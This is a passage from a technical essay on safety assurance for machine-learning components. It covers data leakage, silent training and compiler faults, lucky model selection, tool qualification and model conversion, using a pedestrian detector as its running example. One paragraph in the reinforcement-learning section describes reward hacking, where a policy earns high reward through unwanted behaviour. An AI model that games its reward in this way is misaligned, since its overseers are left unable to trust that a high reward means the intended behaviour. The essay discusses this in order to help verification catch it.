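Augmentation adds altered copies of existing samples. In one AMLAS example, a cancer classifier for chest X-rays must handle rotations of up to 15 degrees, so the team rotates each image in one-degree steps. The labels have to move with the image. If a script rotates the image but not the outline of a tumour 1,000 pixels from the centre, the outline will be about 260 pixels out of place at 15 degrees. Mirroring causes a different error with road signs, because a mirrored "turn left" sign looks like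 "turn right" but keeps its old label. Auditing the original labels won't reveal either error, but drawing the labels on a few dozen augmented images usually exposes both within minutes.

Copies also make a dataset look larger than it is. Thirty rotated versions of one woman's X-ray are still data from only one woman, so a team should count people, not images, when it checks balance.

Simulation can supply scenes that are too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a fast car. But simulated images contain traces of the simulator, and dangerous scenes are often more common in them than in real images. If 90 per cent of the simulated images show danger but only 5 per cent of the real ones do, a model could score well by learning to tell rendered images from photographs. This shortcut would also work on test images drawn from the same mixture, but the car would later fail to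 react to real danger. To detect the problem, the team can test the model separately on safe simulated scenes and dangerous real ones. Where no real footage exists, they can use a dummy on a test track.

Hawkins and colleagues require the team to identify how the simulation differs from the real world and to show that these differences do not matter for safety. They also advise recording the simulator's settings and note that a simulator may need its own approval, much as aviation rules require for some software tools.

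### Splitting the data, and leakage

At the end of the process, the team divides its data into development data, internal test data and verification data. Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the development process, and it makes the model do better in the test than it will in service. It can happen even if nobody copies a file from one set to the other.

The training images for the retinopathy model came from 238,610 people, with an average of nearly seven images per person. If a team held back a random tenth of such images, almost every one would have another image of the same patient, often of the same eye, in the training set. The model could then recognise the patient's blood vessels instead of the disease. Krause and colleagues avoided this by testing on patients who did not appear in the development data. In driving data, the equivalent precaution is to keep all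 the frames from one drive in the same set.

A modest leak between training and test data can make a failing detector pass. Suppose the pedestrian detector is allowed to miss at most 5 per cent of people, and in new scenes it misses 6 per cent. Of 10,000 people in the test images, 3,000 also appear in neighbouring frames of the training data, and the detector finds all of them. It misses 6 per cent of the other 7,000, or 420 people, so the reported miss rate is 4.2 per cent.

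Preprocessing can also leak information from the test set into training. If the team adds rotated copies of its X-rays before splitting the data, copies of one image may end up in both sets. If it uses all its patients to derive the formula for filling in missing blood pressures, the test patients influence the training data. In medical records, timing can cause leaks too. A model that predicts kidney injury 48 hours ahead must not receive a test that a doctor ordered because they already suspected the injury, since the order reveals the answer.

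Repeating the test with another random split does not reveal a leak if the new split also puts images of the same patient in both the training and test sets, because the result will be inflated in the same way. To find the leak, the team can compare patient numbers and recording times, search for near-identical images, and check whether each input would exist when the prediction is made. Performance may drop sharply in a test at a new hospital, but that alone does not prove leakage, because Song and colleagues found that differences between populations can also lower performance.

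Verification data can also leak to developers through reports. Hawkins and colleagues want the details of this data hidden from developers, because training can always produce a model that handles one particular image correctly and still fails on others like it. If verifiers report that the detector missed the man behind the white van in image 4,217, the developers can fix that miss without fixing similar ones. It is better to report that the detector misses people half hidden behind vehicles, and to test it on new images of such people in the next round.

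## Errors in training and model selection

A team can train a dangerous model even on accurate, well-balanced data. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, so a mistake in the loss function, the code that computes it or the training settings can affect every output of the finished model.

### An objective that weighs harms wrongly

Suppose the imaginary pedestrian detector estimates the probability *p* that each patch of road contains a person, and the car brakes when *p* exceeds a threshold. A common loss function penalises a miss and a false alarm equally. If, according to the hazard analysis, a miss is 100 times as harmful as needless braking, the car should brake whenever 100*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 1 per cent. With the usual threshold of 50 per cent, it would drive on towards a patch with a 40 per cent chance of containing a person.

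Changing the decision threshold helps only if the model's probabilities are reliable, and a loss dominated by common cases can leave them unreliable for rare ones. One developer interviewed for *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) had to replace a loss function because the model trained with it predicted one class very well and the others badly.

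The team can detect this error by counting each type of mistake separately and checking whether the loss keeps falling while the number of dangerous mistakes does not. In an AMLAS example about referrals for retinal disease, a model classified urgent cases as routine 13 times, and one specialist did so 20 times. An accuracy figure would have combined these mistakes with harmless ones. The team controls the error by writing down how harmful each type of mistake is and having the people who did the hazard analysis check the loss against that record.

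### Faults in the training code

At each training step, the program computes a gradient from a small batch of examples, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, adds each new gradient to the stored ones until the program clears them. If a programmer forgets to clear the stored gradients, every update also includes those from earlier batches. The program still runs and the loss may still fall, but the model can end up worse than it should be.

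Humbatova and colleagues made one of the first large catalogues of such faults. They read 1,059 bug reports, code changes and forum discussions, interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, and identified 375 faults specific to deep learning. Training was the largest category, and the interviews contributed about four times as many training faults as the public records did. The researchers' explanation is that people can't usually solve a training problem by posting a question online. A team that builds its list of errors from public bug reports will therefore collect many crashes and too few faults that lower quality without crashing the program. For example, one interviewee had loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order, but the program still ran, and the interviewee never understood why.

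Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, studied only the quiet faults. They collected 88 with known causes and traced 32 per cent to the user's code and 32 per cent to the training framework. Hardware, compilers and mathematical routines accounted for most of the rest. Watching the loss is a poor way to catch such faults. A library fault that affected the training of BLOOM-176B, a large language model, went undetected for ten days because loss and accuracy looked normal.

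The tool TrainCheck learns rules from sample training programs and checks whether a new program follows them as it runs. One rule is that copies of the same weights on different processors must stay equal. The tool caught 18 of 20 reproduced faults within a single training step, whereas existing methods caught two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). TrainCheck's developers chose the 20 faults and did not design the tool to detect poorly chosen settings.

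Checks on the model alone miss most of these faults. *torchtest2* (2026), which describes a tool for testing models before training, examined 18 silent errors from the TrainCheck collection and found that such a tool could not detect 15 of them. Those 15 were in places such as the training loop, the data loading or the software that spreads work over several processors.

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader set of checks that Amazon uses for training language models. The checks found 61 problems across 13 combinations of model and training framework, and 32 of the problems were silent. Each check compares one part of the process with a reference that the code under test did not produce. For example, a training step with a learning rate of zero must leave the weights exactly as they were. Where a tolerance could hide a fault, the check plants that fault in a copy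 of its input and passes only if it detects the planted fault.

The same ideas work on a small project. The pedestrian team can recompute the loss separately for a few images and confirm that every parameter meant to change does change. It can also delete the clearing instruction on purpose to test whether its checks detect the error.

### Badly chosen settings

Developers also choose settings, called hyperparameters, that training does not adjust. The learning rate, for instance, controls the size of each update. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) lists 25 reproducible faults, of which 7 involve hyperparameters, more than any other category. One of Humbatova's interviewees found that changing the learning rate by a factor of 10 or 100 could alter accuracy by up to 10 or 15 per cent.

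A bad setting may make the loss fluctuate or level off early, or make the training score far higher than the score on internal test data. Results that vary between repeated runs are another sign. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found that, as the learning rate rose, accuracy began to fall at the same point where the runs began to differ significantly in underlying accuracy.

The usual control is to try a range of values and keep the best, but the team needs to define "best" carefully. Many teams stop training once the average loss stops improving. If night scenes make up 2 per cent of the data, the average may level off while the detector is still improving at night. The team should therefore compare settings under each condition that matters for safety. A suboptimal setting is not a hazardous error if the model meets its requirements under all of these conditions.

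### A cue that happens to predict the label

During training, a model learns to use any feature of the input that lowers the loss, even if it is unrelated to the task. Suppose most pedestrians in the training images are on zebra crossings. The stripes are large and easy to detect, so the model may rely on them to identify pedestrians. This can happen even if every label is correct and the dataset includes pedestrians elsewhere, because there may be too few of them to prevent it.

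As with the dusty camera lens, ordinary test images can hide the problem because they share the pattern. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 pedestrians in the test are on crossings, and the detector finds 891 of them but only 60 of the other 100. It finds 951 in total, or 95.1 per cent, which meets a requirement to miss no more than 5 per cent even though it misses 40 per cent of the pedestrians who are not on crossings.

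Testers can expose the shortcut with images in which the cue and the labelled object appear separately, such as people away from crossings and crossings with nobody on them. They can also paint out the stripes around a clearly visible person. If the detection disappears, the model was relying on the stripes. The remedy is to add training images that show people and crossings separately, then repeat the test. Somebody has to suspect the cue before they can test for it, so a team should ask what else usually appears in the images of each class.

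### Differences between runs that should be identical

A programmer can make the random starting values and the random order of the examples repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random sequence. Two runs can still differ because computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00 each time, but adding the two small numbers first and then adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors carry out many additions in parallel and do not always finish them in the same order.

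Pham, Qian and colleagues trained each of several networks 16 times with the same data and settings to measure how much accuracy varied (*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, 2020). For one small network, accuracy ranged from 87.8 to 98.6 per cent, even after they excluded runs that had plainly failed. For a larger image classifier, accuracy still ranged from 77.3 to 80.2 per cent with every seed fixed.

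Accuracy varied much more within single classes. In those fixed-seed runs, accuracy on images of camels ranged from 38.1 to 90.5 per cent. This was the most extreme result among 100 classes, and the two percentages match 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21, so the class may have had very few test images. Still, it shows that a stable average can hide large variation within a class. In a survey by the same researchers, 83.8 per cent of 901 people with deep-learning experience were unaware or unsure that such variation exists when all the seeds are fixed.

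*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) later found the same contrast between averages and individual cases. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, but two models from the same setup gave different answers on 5.5 to 24.9 per cent of cases, depending on the experiment. Two pedestrian detectors with the same miss rate may therefore miss different people.

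In the largest recent study, *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each. Unusually bad runs were nearly three times as common in time-series forecasting as in image classification. Among the image classifiers, a good average did not predict consistent results. Coakley and Gundersen conclude that unusually bad runs are a serious concern in high-stakes uses.

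When a trained model stays fixed in service, as it does in a car, a bad training run harms nobody if testing rejects it. The danger is greater when a team retrains the model but relies on the old test results, or when its test is too small to tell a bad run from a good one. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes a robot arm trained twice on the same 100 demonstrations. One version succeeded in 6 of 10 trials, while the other succeeded in none, either then or on a retest. With 200 demonstrations, one version succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, but in only 2 when it was tested again six days later.

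Variation between runs can also mislead a team comparing two training methods. For a language model trained by trial and error, *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that one measure of behaviour changed by +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three runs with the same objective. A team with only one run could have concluded either that the objective helped or that it did harm. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found that only 22 analysed the variation between multiple runs.

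Developers can remove much of the variation by fixing seeds, loading data in a single process and choosing deterministic versions of each operation. Deterministic operations can slow training. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that training a small network took 0.48 seconds with a deterministic operation and 0.18 seconds without it. Repeatability makes a failure easier to investigate, but it does not make the model safer, because a fixed seed can reproduce a bad model every time. It is more important to verify the exact model that will go into the product, and to do so again after every retraining.

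### Choosing the best of many candidates

Developers usually train many candidate models and keep the one that scores best on internal test data. That model's score is often partly due to luck. Suppose 50 candidates all have a true accuracy of 95 per cent, make their errors independently, and are tested on the same 1,000 cases.

- The standard deviation of one candidate's score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0069, or 0.69 percentage points.
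- The highest of 50 independent scores lies, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean.
- The expected best score is 95 + 2.25 × 0.69 ≈ 96.5 per cent.

All 50 candidates are equally good, but the winner's apparent error rate is 30 per cent lower than its true rate. If the safety requirement is 96 per cent, each candidate has about an 8 per cent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of the 50 passes is about 98 per cent, even though none of them meets the requirement.

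Rare conditions make this worse. If only 50 of the test images show night scenes, and each candidate has a true error rate of 5 per cent at night, the chance that at least one candidate gets all 50 right is also about 98 per cent.

Fresh verification data removes this bias because it wasn't used to choose the winner. On 1,000 new cases, the winner's expected score is 95 per cent again, and its chance of reaching 96 per cent falls back to about 8 per cent. Sampling error remains, so the new score would usually lie between about 93.6 and 96.4 per cent. Fresh data doesn't correct errors caused by a labelling rule or an accidental cue that it shares with the old data.

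Verification data also provides an independent check on only one choice of model. If the team tests ten such models in turn and stops when one passes, the chance of a false pass rises to about 57 per cent. Paterson and colleagues sensibly use verification data only after the developers have decided that a model is fit for release. The team also needs to count its failed attempts and either collect new data or set a stricter pass mark for later attempts.

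Real candidates learn from the same data and tend to fail on the same cases, which reduces the effect. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected excess halves to about 0.75 points. Real candidates also differ in quality, so picking a high scorer is still reasonable. In the stop-sign example of Paterson and colleagues, several candidates meet the requirements, and the team looks for the best compromise between missed signs and false detections. Luck can affect both measures, so neither of the chosen model's scores is a fair estimate of its performance.

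### What the development log can show

Under AMLAS, the model development log records the model type, settings, thresholds, stopping rule and software tools, and how each of these choices affects performance or robustness. The log is the only evidence for claims G4.5 to G4.7, which concern the model type, parameters and process. The next table assesses the log against each error above.

| Error | What a careful log would contain | What could show that the error is absent or harmless |
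|---|---|---|
| Objective weighs harms wrongly | The weights and the reason for them | Comparison with the hazard analysis, and counts of each type of mistake |
| Fault in the training code | Nothing, because nobody decided to make it | Independent recalculation and deliberately planted faults |
| Bad settings | The values tried and the one chosen | Scores for each safety-related condition |
| Accidental cue | Usually nothing | Tests in which the cue and the label come apart |
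| Variation between runs | Seeds and scores, if someone recorded them | Verification of the exact model to be released |
| Lucky selection | The number of candidates, if it includes the rejected ones | Fresh verification data |

The log lets a reviewer challenge the developers' reasons, but it cannot show that errors are absent. In the stop-sign example, the team starts from a network already used in an autonomous truck. Its recorded reason is that it believes the two driving settings are similar enough for the old weights to be a good starting point without compromising the safety requirements, but only testing can confirm this.

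The log is still hard to replace as evidence about lucky selection, because nobody can tell from a finished model how many others the team rejected. It would be stronger if software automatically recorded the code version, data version, seed and scores of every run, including abandoned ones. If the team also added the results of its checks on the training code, the log could support a limited claim that certain listed faults would have triggered certain checks, and that none of those checks was triggered. Wen and colleagues add a useful rule that a check never counts as a pass if it cannot complete its comparison.

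### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error method behind the emergency braking system in the DeepSTPA example. A program called an agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training aims to find a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that earns the most reward over time. There is no fixed set of labelled examples, so the data stage of AMLAS does not fit directly. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents an adapted method, AMLAS-RL.

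Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal. The safety requirements are:

- **SR1:** it arrives before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- **SR2:** it spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- **SR3:** it hits the obstacle with a probability of no more than 0.1.

The reward increases as the vehicle gets closer to the goal, with penalties of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. One collision therefore carries the same penalty as 100 steps in an unsafe zone, five times the limit in SR2. The reward has no term for energy, and training episodes could last 500 steps even though the energy supply lasts only 250. The team allowed this to encourage exploration.

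In 1,000 internal trials, the vehicle reached the goal in 60.2 per cent and hit the obstacle in 7.56 per cent. Under the test's rules, it must have run out of energy in the other 32 per cent. Successful trips used an average of 89 of the 250 energy units, so in many of those trials the vehicle was probably stuck or circling rather than slightly too slow. The lack of an energy term in the reward may not be the cause, but a reward without one does little to discourage this kind of failure.

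The printed reward formula also contains a sign error. It subtracts a penalty that is already negative, so a collision would add 10 to the reward. The low collision rate suggests that the program had the right sign. In training code, the same error would teach the vehicle to hit the obstacle, and developers could justify the size of the penalty in a log without noticing that its sign was wrong. A test that places the vehicle on the obstacle and checks the reward would reveal the error immediately.

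A reward can also be wrong even if its formula has no mistakes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous for some loads. The sign of reward hacking is that the reward rises while the behaviour is bad, so they want verification to measure behaviour in potentially unsafe situations instead of relying on the reward.

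Imrie and colleagues' vehicle met all three requirements, as they measured them, in 500 trials from random starting positions. But in 250 trials that began close to the obstacle, it reached the goal only 57.6 per cent of the time and spent an average of 23.48 steps in unsafe zones. They conclude that it fails SR1 and SR2 in this situation, and advise going back to the data stage. The shortfall on SR1 could be chance in a sample of 250, but the zone result is clearer because even the average exceeds the limit.

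An average is a weak test of SR2 because the requirement sets a limit for each mission. If four missions each spend 5 steps in unsafe zones and the fifth spends 60, the average is 16, but the fifth mission still breaks the limit.

The simulator can also introduce development errors. If it gives every floor the same grip, the agent may learn to turn at the last moment, and the real vehicle will then slide into obstacles on wet floors. Tests in the same simulator would not reveal this error. Imrie and colleagues apply the four data properties to training in simulation. The simulator must reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and produce inputs like those in service (relevance), while training must revisit situations where appropriate (balance). Their example assumes that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, and they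 plan to continue with a physical robot. A team with a real vehicle would need to vary grip and sensor noise during training and compare simulated trips with physical ones.

AMLAS-RL changes the documents that support the safety argument more than the argument itself. A training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replace the three datasets. The development log includes the reward function, and the log of erroneous behaviour must cover sequences of states because a single action may look harmless. Imrie and colleagues do not provide a revised argument pattern, so they leave the wording of the claims unchanged.

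This leaves a gap at G3.1, the claim that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. In reinforcement learning, the data depend on the simulator and on where the agent goes, which depends on the reward. Imrie and colleagues recognise this overlap between the data and learning stages but leave it to future work. For now, a team could replace G3.1 with separate claims about the simulator, the training plan and the reward, each with its own list of potentially hazardous errors.

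## Errors from tools, reused models, conversion and updates

The pedestrian team writes only a small part of the software that trains and runs its detector. Other people supply the libraries, compilers, chips and perhaps a pretrained network, and an AI assistant may write some of the code. A fault in any of these can reach the car even if the team's data and training decisions were sound.

### Silent faults in frameworks and compilers

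A TensorFlow user trained a small model to 100 per cent accuracy, saved it, immediately reloaded it and measured 50 per cent. The framework had altered the weights while reloading them, without showing an error message. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,168 closed issue reports about Keras, TensorFlow's high-level programming interface, and found 77 reproducible faults that gave no warning. Wrong calculations were the largest group (29.9 per cent), followed by wrong parameter settings (20.8 per cent). Only ten faults concerned saving and reloading, but six of those completely changed the model's results.

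Scoring the model again after loading it will catch a reloading fault. Other faults are harder to catch. In one, the optimiser kept using the old learning rate after the user had set it to zero partway through a run. Wen and colleagues check that a step with a learning rate of zero leaves the weights unchanged, but this would probably miss the fault unless the check also changed the rate mid-run. In another, Keras averaged the loss over batches without allowing for a smaller last batch. With a batch of two samples at a mean loss of 10 and a last batch of one at 9, it reported 9.5 instead of 9.67. The weights were still correct, but teams use the reported loss to decide when to stop training and which model to keep.

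Compilers rewrite a model into faster code for a particular chip. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied torch.compile, the compiler that comes with PyTorch. Of 296 issues that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority in the year to April 2025, 57 concerned compiled models that silently gave wrong outputs. One such fault stopped the language model OLMo from converging in training. These counts show which problems the developers took seriously, but not how likely the compiler is to break a particular model, because nobody counts the models that compile correctly.

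Li and colleagues then sorted 116 confirmed faults by cause. The most common kind, at 21.6 per cent, involved operations that overwrite numbers in place. Two names in a program can refer to the same stored numbers, and a compiler that fails to account for this may use a value after another operation has overwritten it. Five existing testing tools together found only 33.8 per cent of the faults in a benchmark. They found none of the faults in which the compiler misinterpreted the program's structure, because these often arise from statements that calculate nothing, and the tools did not test such statements.

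A clean result from a public testing tool is therefore weak evidence, and a better tool would not fully solve the problem. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) divides silent library faults into nine kinds and concludes that no universal check can reliably catch them all. Because the loss can look normal despite a fault, *TTrace* (2025) proposes comparing intermediate values with those of a reference program, with a tolerance based on how much rounding alone could make them differ.

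A quick check of the initial loss is worth running after every framework upgrade. DeepChecker, a tool that *torchtest2* describes, compares the loss before training with its expected value. A road-sign classifier that spreads its probability evenly over 43 classes should start with a loss of ln 43 ≈ 3.76. If the loss starts somewhere else after an upgrade, the team should find out why before training.

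### Chips that miscalculate

Memory often has error-correcting codes, which typically repair one flipped bit and detect two, but these codes don't catch errors a processor makes in multiplication. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that such errors disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models about once every one to two weeks, and that Meta reported six incidents in a 54-day run. Those runs used huge numbers of chips, so a team training a small detector should see far fewer of these errors.

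Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits while training small language models, then compared each run with an identical one without faults. In one experiment, the final loss stayed near normal in most runs, but the weights ended up different in all of them. They used a single processor and far more faults than real hardware produces, so the experiment shows what can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that the largest immediate deviation is not always the most harmful, because some errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates.

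A hardware fault of this kind is random, but its effect on the weights becomes a systematic error once it is copied to every car that receives the model. Repeating a suspicious training step can limit the damage, but the team still has to verify the finished weights.

### How far a team must trust a tool

No team can examine every tool in this depth. Standards for cars and aircraft let it concentrate on tools whose mistakes could matter and would go unnoticed. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, describe how they apply the rules of ISO 26262:

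1. List every tool and each way the team uses it.
2. For each use, ask whether a tool failure could put a safety-related fault into the product or let an existing one pass. If neither is possible, the use has no impact and needs no further analysis.
3. For the remaining uses, work out what could go wrong, either by going through the tool's functions or by applying guidewords such as "too few" to its output files.
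4. For each failure, look for a check that already exists in the process and rate the confidence that it would prevent or detect the failure. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* gives the ratings as high, medium and everything else.
5. Read off the tool confidence level. A use with no impact, or with high confidence in detection, gets level 1 and needs no qualification. Medium confidence gives level 2, and anything lower gives level 3.

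Qualification means producing separate evidence that the tool works for this use, for example through extensive tests. The next table shows the procedure applied to the pedestrian team, with illustrative ratings.

| Tool and use | Possible failure | Existing check | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converter, with no testing afterwards | It translates one operation wrongly | None | 3 |
| Converter, followed by full verification on the car's computer | It translates one operation wrongly | A repeat of every safety test | 1, for failures that the test images would expose |
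| Script that counts missed pedestrians | It skips people at the edge of the image | Occasional counts by hand | 2 |
| Program that makes slides for meetings | It prints a chart in the wrong colours | None needed | 1 |

The same converter appears at two levels because the level depends on how the converter is used. A supplier's certificate is therefore not enough to qualify it. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* (2021) notes that the tool's user is fully responsible for qualification, which holds for one specific application, although the supplier can help by providing documents and test reports.

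Training frameworks are harder to classify because nobody can read the weights they produce. *Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019) predicts that several machine-learning tools will be classified at level 2 or 3, since other means rarely reveal their errors. That seems right for errors that affect rare inputs. But it also assigns one tool level 2 because thousands of computers run it and its makers test it extensively. This confuses the tool's level, which depends on whether the team's own process would notice an error, with its later qualification, where the makers' tests count as evidence.

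Aviation reaches a similar result by a different method. According to Rapita Systems, a vendor of test tools, DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified when a team uses it to meet an objective of the standard and does not verify its output. Qualification levels run from 1, the strictest, to 5. If the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software and could insert an error, the level ranges from 1 for the most critical software to 4 for the least. A tool that could only fail to detect an error usually needs level 5, but it needs level 4 if the software is in one of the two most critical classes and the team relies on the tool to drop other checks. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a team moving to DO-178C from an earlier version should requalify an older checking tool if it now needs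 level 4.

For a learned component, both schemes imply that the team should examine the scoring script and the test equipment first, because it relies on verification to catch faults in the framework, the compiler and the chips. A script of 200 lines is also much easier to check than a framework.

A runtime library installed in the car is part of the product, so qualifying it as a tool is not enough. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) reports that ISO 26262 allows outside libraries if their developers followed the necessary safety standards, but that much open-source software for automated vehicles does not meet this condition.

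### Converting the model for the car

A trained detector usually has to fit on a smaller computer than the one that trained it. A typical conversion has five steps.

1. The training framework exports the model as a graph of operations, often in ONNX, a common exchange format.
2. A converter replaces each operation with one that the target supports.
3. An optimiser merges operations and removes those that only training needs.
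4. Quantisation replaces 32-bit numbers with whole numbers of 8 bits, which take a quarter of the memory.
5. A compiler produces code for the chip, and a lightweight library runs it.

*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) analysed 200 issues with ONNX converters and traced about 75 per cent of the defects to the second step. In a third of the reported failures, the model converted but no longer computed the same thing. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) found that only 4.1 per cent of 147 conversion faults were cases where conversion seemed to succeed but produced an unexpected model. The shares differ partly because the studies looked at different software and used different categories. Both shares are probably too low, because wrong answers are easier to miss than crashes and so less likely to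 be reported.

Quantisation loses information even when the converter works perfectly. To store values between *x*min and *x*max in 8 bits, the converter divides the range into 255 equal steps:

- Step size: *s* = (*x*max − *x*min) / 255.
- Zero point, the whole number that stands for zero: *z* = round(−*x*min / *s*).
- Stored number: *q* = round(*x* / *s*) + *z*, limited to the range 0 to 255.
- Recovered value: *s* × (*q* − *z*).

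For values from −6 to 6, *s* = 12 / 255 ≈ 0.047 and *z* = 128. Suppose the detector gives a patch of road a score of 2.03 for "pedestrian" and 2.01 for "background". Dividing by *s* gives 43.14 and 42.71, which both round to 43 and are restored as 2.02. The original model would have reported a pedestrian, but the converted model's answer depends on how the program breaks ties. Two scores 0.02 apart become equal in roughly 57 per cent of cases, and in the rest a rounding boundary falls between them and they end up one step apart.

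The range comes from a sample of images that the team runs through the model beforehand. If the sample contains only daylight scenes and a night scene later produces values of 6.4 and 7.5, the converter stores both as 255, which converts back to 5.98. A single extreme value in the sample can also make the range too wide. If it stretches the range to 60, each step becomes 0.26 wide and many more scores merge. The sample is easy to overlook because it isn't used for training, but it needs the same check for relevance and completeness as the training data.

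Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model was converted correctly. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) found negligible changes in overall accuracy, but a sample-by-sample comparison showed high misclassification rates for two image classifiers converted to CoreML, Apple's format. The ONNX versions of the same classifiers did much better.

### Preprocessing that differs between training and use

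The training program and the car often prepare images with different code. A colour image stores red, green and blue values for each pixel, and some libraries put blue first. If the car's code swaps the order, a red stop sign reaches the model as a blue one. Such obvious errors usually ruin the results, so somebody notices. Differences in how the code shrinks images are harder to notice. Training code might average each block of 4 × 4 pixels while the car's code keeps one pixel in 16 to save time. Large objects look much the same, but a distant person's leg, two pixels wide, can vanish.

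Paterson and colleagues ask the development team to repeat its verification on the deployment hardware. In their stop-sign example, the device is the one the developers had assumed, but it needs a lighter library that quantises the weights, so the earlier verification results no longer apply. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, likewise lists implementing the trained model and verifying the resulting "inference model" as separate steps.

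The rerun can still miss a mismatch if engineers load images that the training code has already prepared, because the car's own preprocessing then never runs. A better sequence starts from raw camera frames:

- Send the same frames through both preprocessing programs and compare the results pixel by pixel. This isolates preprocessing.
- Send the same prepared images through the original and converted models and compare scores. This isolates conversion.
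- Run the whole chain on the car's computer, from raw frames to final output, and score it against the safety requirement under each condition.

A quantised model will not match the original exactly, so the second comparison needs a tolerance. The team can easily set a limit on the difference in scores, but a difference of 0.02 can be harmless in one image and cause the model to miss a pedestrian in another. The team should therefore also list every pedestrian that the original model found and the converted one missed.

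### Pretrained models

The team might start from a network that another company trained on hundreds of millions of web images, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on the team's own street scenes. The team can support the usual AMLAS claims about its data and development process for the fine-tuning. It has no labelling rule, list of rejected models or log for the supplier's part, so there it cannot support G3.3, that the data satisfy the data requirements, or G4.7, that the development process was appropriate. The supplier's mistakes may survive the fine-tuning. For example, if the supplier blurred faces for privacy, the network may have learned that people have blurred faces.

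The independence of verification (G5.2) also becomes doubtful, because the web images that the supplier used may include a public test set, and the team cannot check for overlap. The team can avoid this problem by recording new verification images after the supplier has released the network.

Other evidence can replace part of what is missing. The supplier may answer specific questions or agree in the contract to let an auditor see its records. Both are worth requesting before signing. The team can also turn each suspected error into a test, such as showing the detector the same people with and without blurred faces. It can also give the model a smaller role by letting radar trigger the brakes without confirmation from the camera. None of this restores the process claim, because the tests cover only errors that somebody suspected. The remaining gap is an assurance deficit, and radar's ability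 to trigger the brakes alone is probably the strongest reason to accept it.

Engineers have faced a similar problem with purchased and reused software for decades. For airborne software approved under an older standard, the FAA wants the applicant to review the software's service history, resolve known safety problems, and confirm that its developers worked to a high enough level for the new use. If the software then needs no changes, the original approval can stand.

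This argument transfers badly to pretrained networks. It relies on an earlier approval in which someone inspected the process, and most pretrained networks have never had one. In this simple form, it also applies only to unmodified software, and fine-tuning can change every weight. Service history is weaker evidence too. A network may have sorted holiday photographs for years without apparent trouble, but nobody reported the people it missed, and few of those people were crossing a road at night. The history would be stronger evidence if the same frozen network had run in similar cars and someone had recorded its misses.

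### AI systems that write code, labels and tests

A team may also use an AI system to write its training code, label images or draft tests. Standards so far give little specific guidance on this. ISO says that ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. The certifier UL Solutions lists confidence in AI development frameworks and tools among the specification's topics, which is consistent with ISO's statement because a framework for building AI need not use AI itself. ELISA (2026), a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical uses of Linux, points to an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools in the draft of another standard, ISO 22440.

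The existing logic of tool qualification covers AI-based tools reasonably well. In a 2026 paper on AI in aviation, EASA proposes that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Without that check, people who rely on the output should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A coding assistant is very hard to qualify because the same request can produce different programs, so in practice the team has to verify the code it writes.

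The difficulty arises when the assistant also writes the tests. For example, a requirement might count a predicted box as a detection only if it matches the true box well enough. The usual measure divides the area where the boxes overlap by the total area they cover together, and the result must be at least 0.5. The assistant misreads this and divides by the area of the predicted box alone. For a person who fills 40 × 100 pixels, the detector draws a 20 × 20 pixel box around the head.

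- Correct score: 400 / 4,000 = 0.1, so the detection fails.
- Score from the faulty code: 400 / 400 = 1.0, so it passes.

When the assistant is asked for tests, it repeats the misreading and writes one that expects a small box inside a large one to score 1.0. The code passes every test. Planting faults in the code to check the tests does not expose the mistake, because the tests accept the wrong formula and would reject the correct one.

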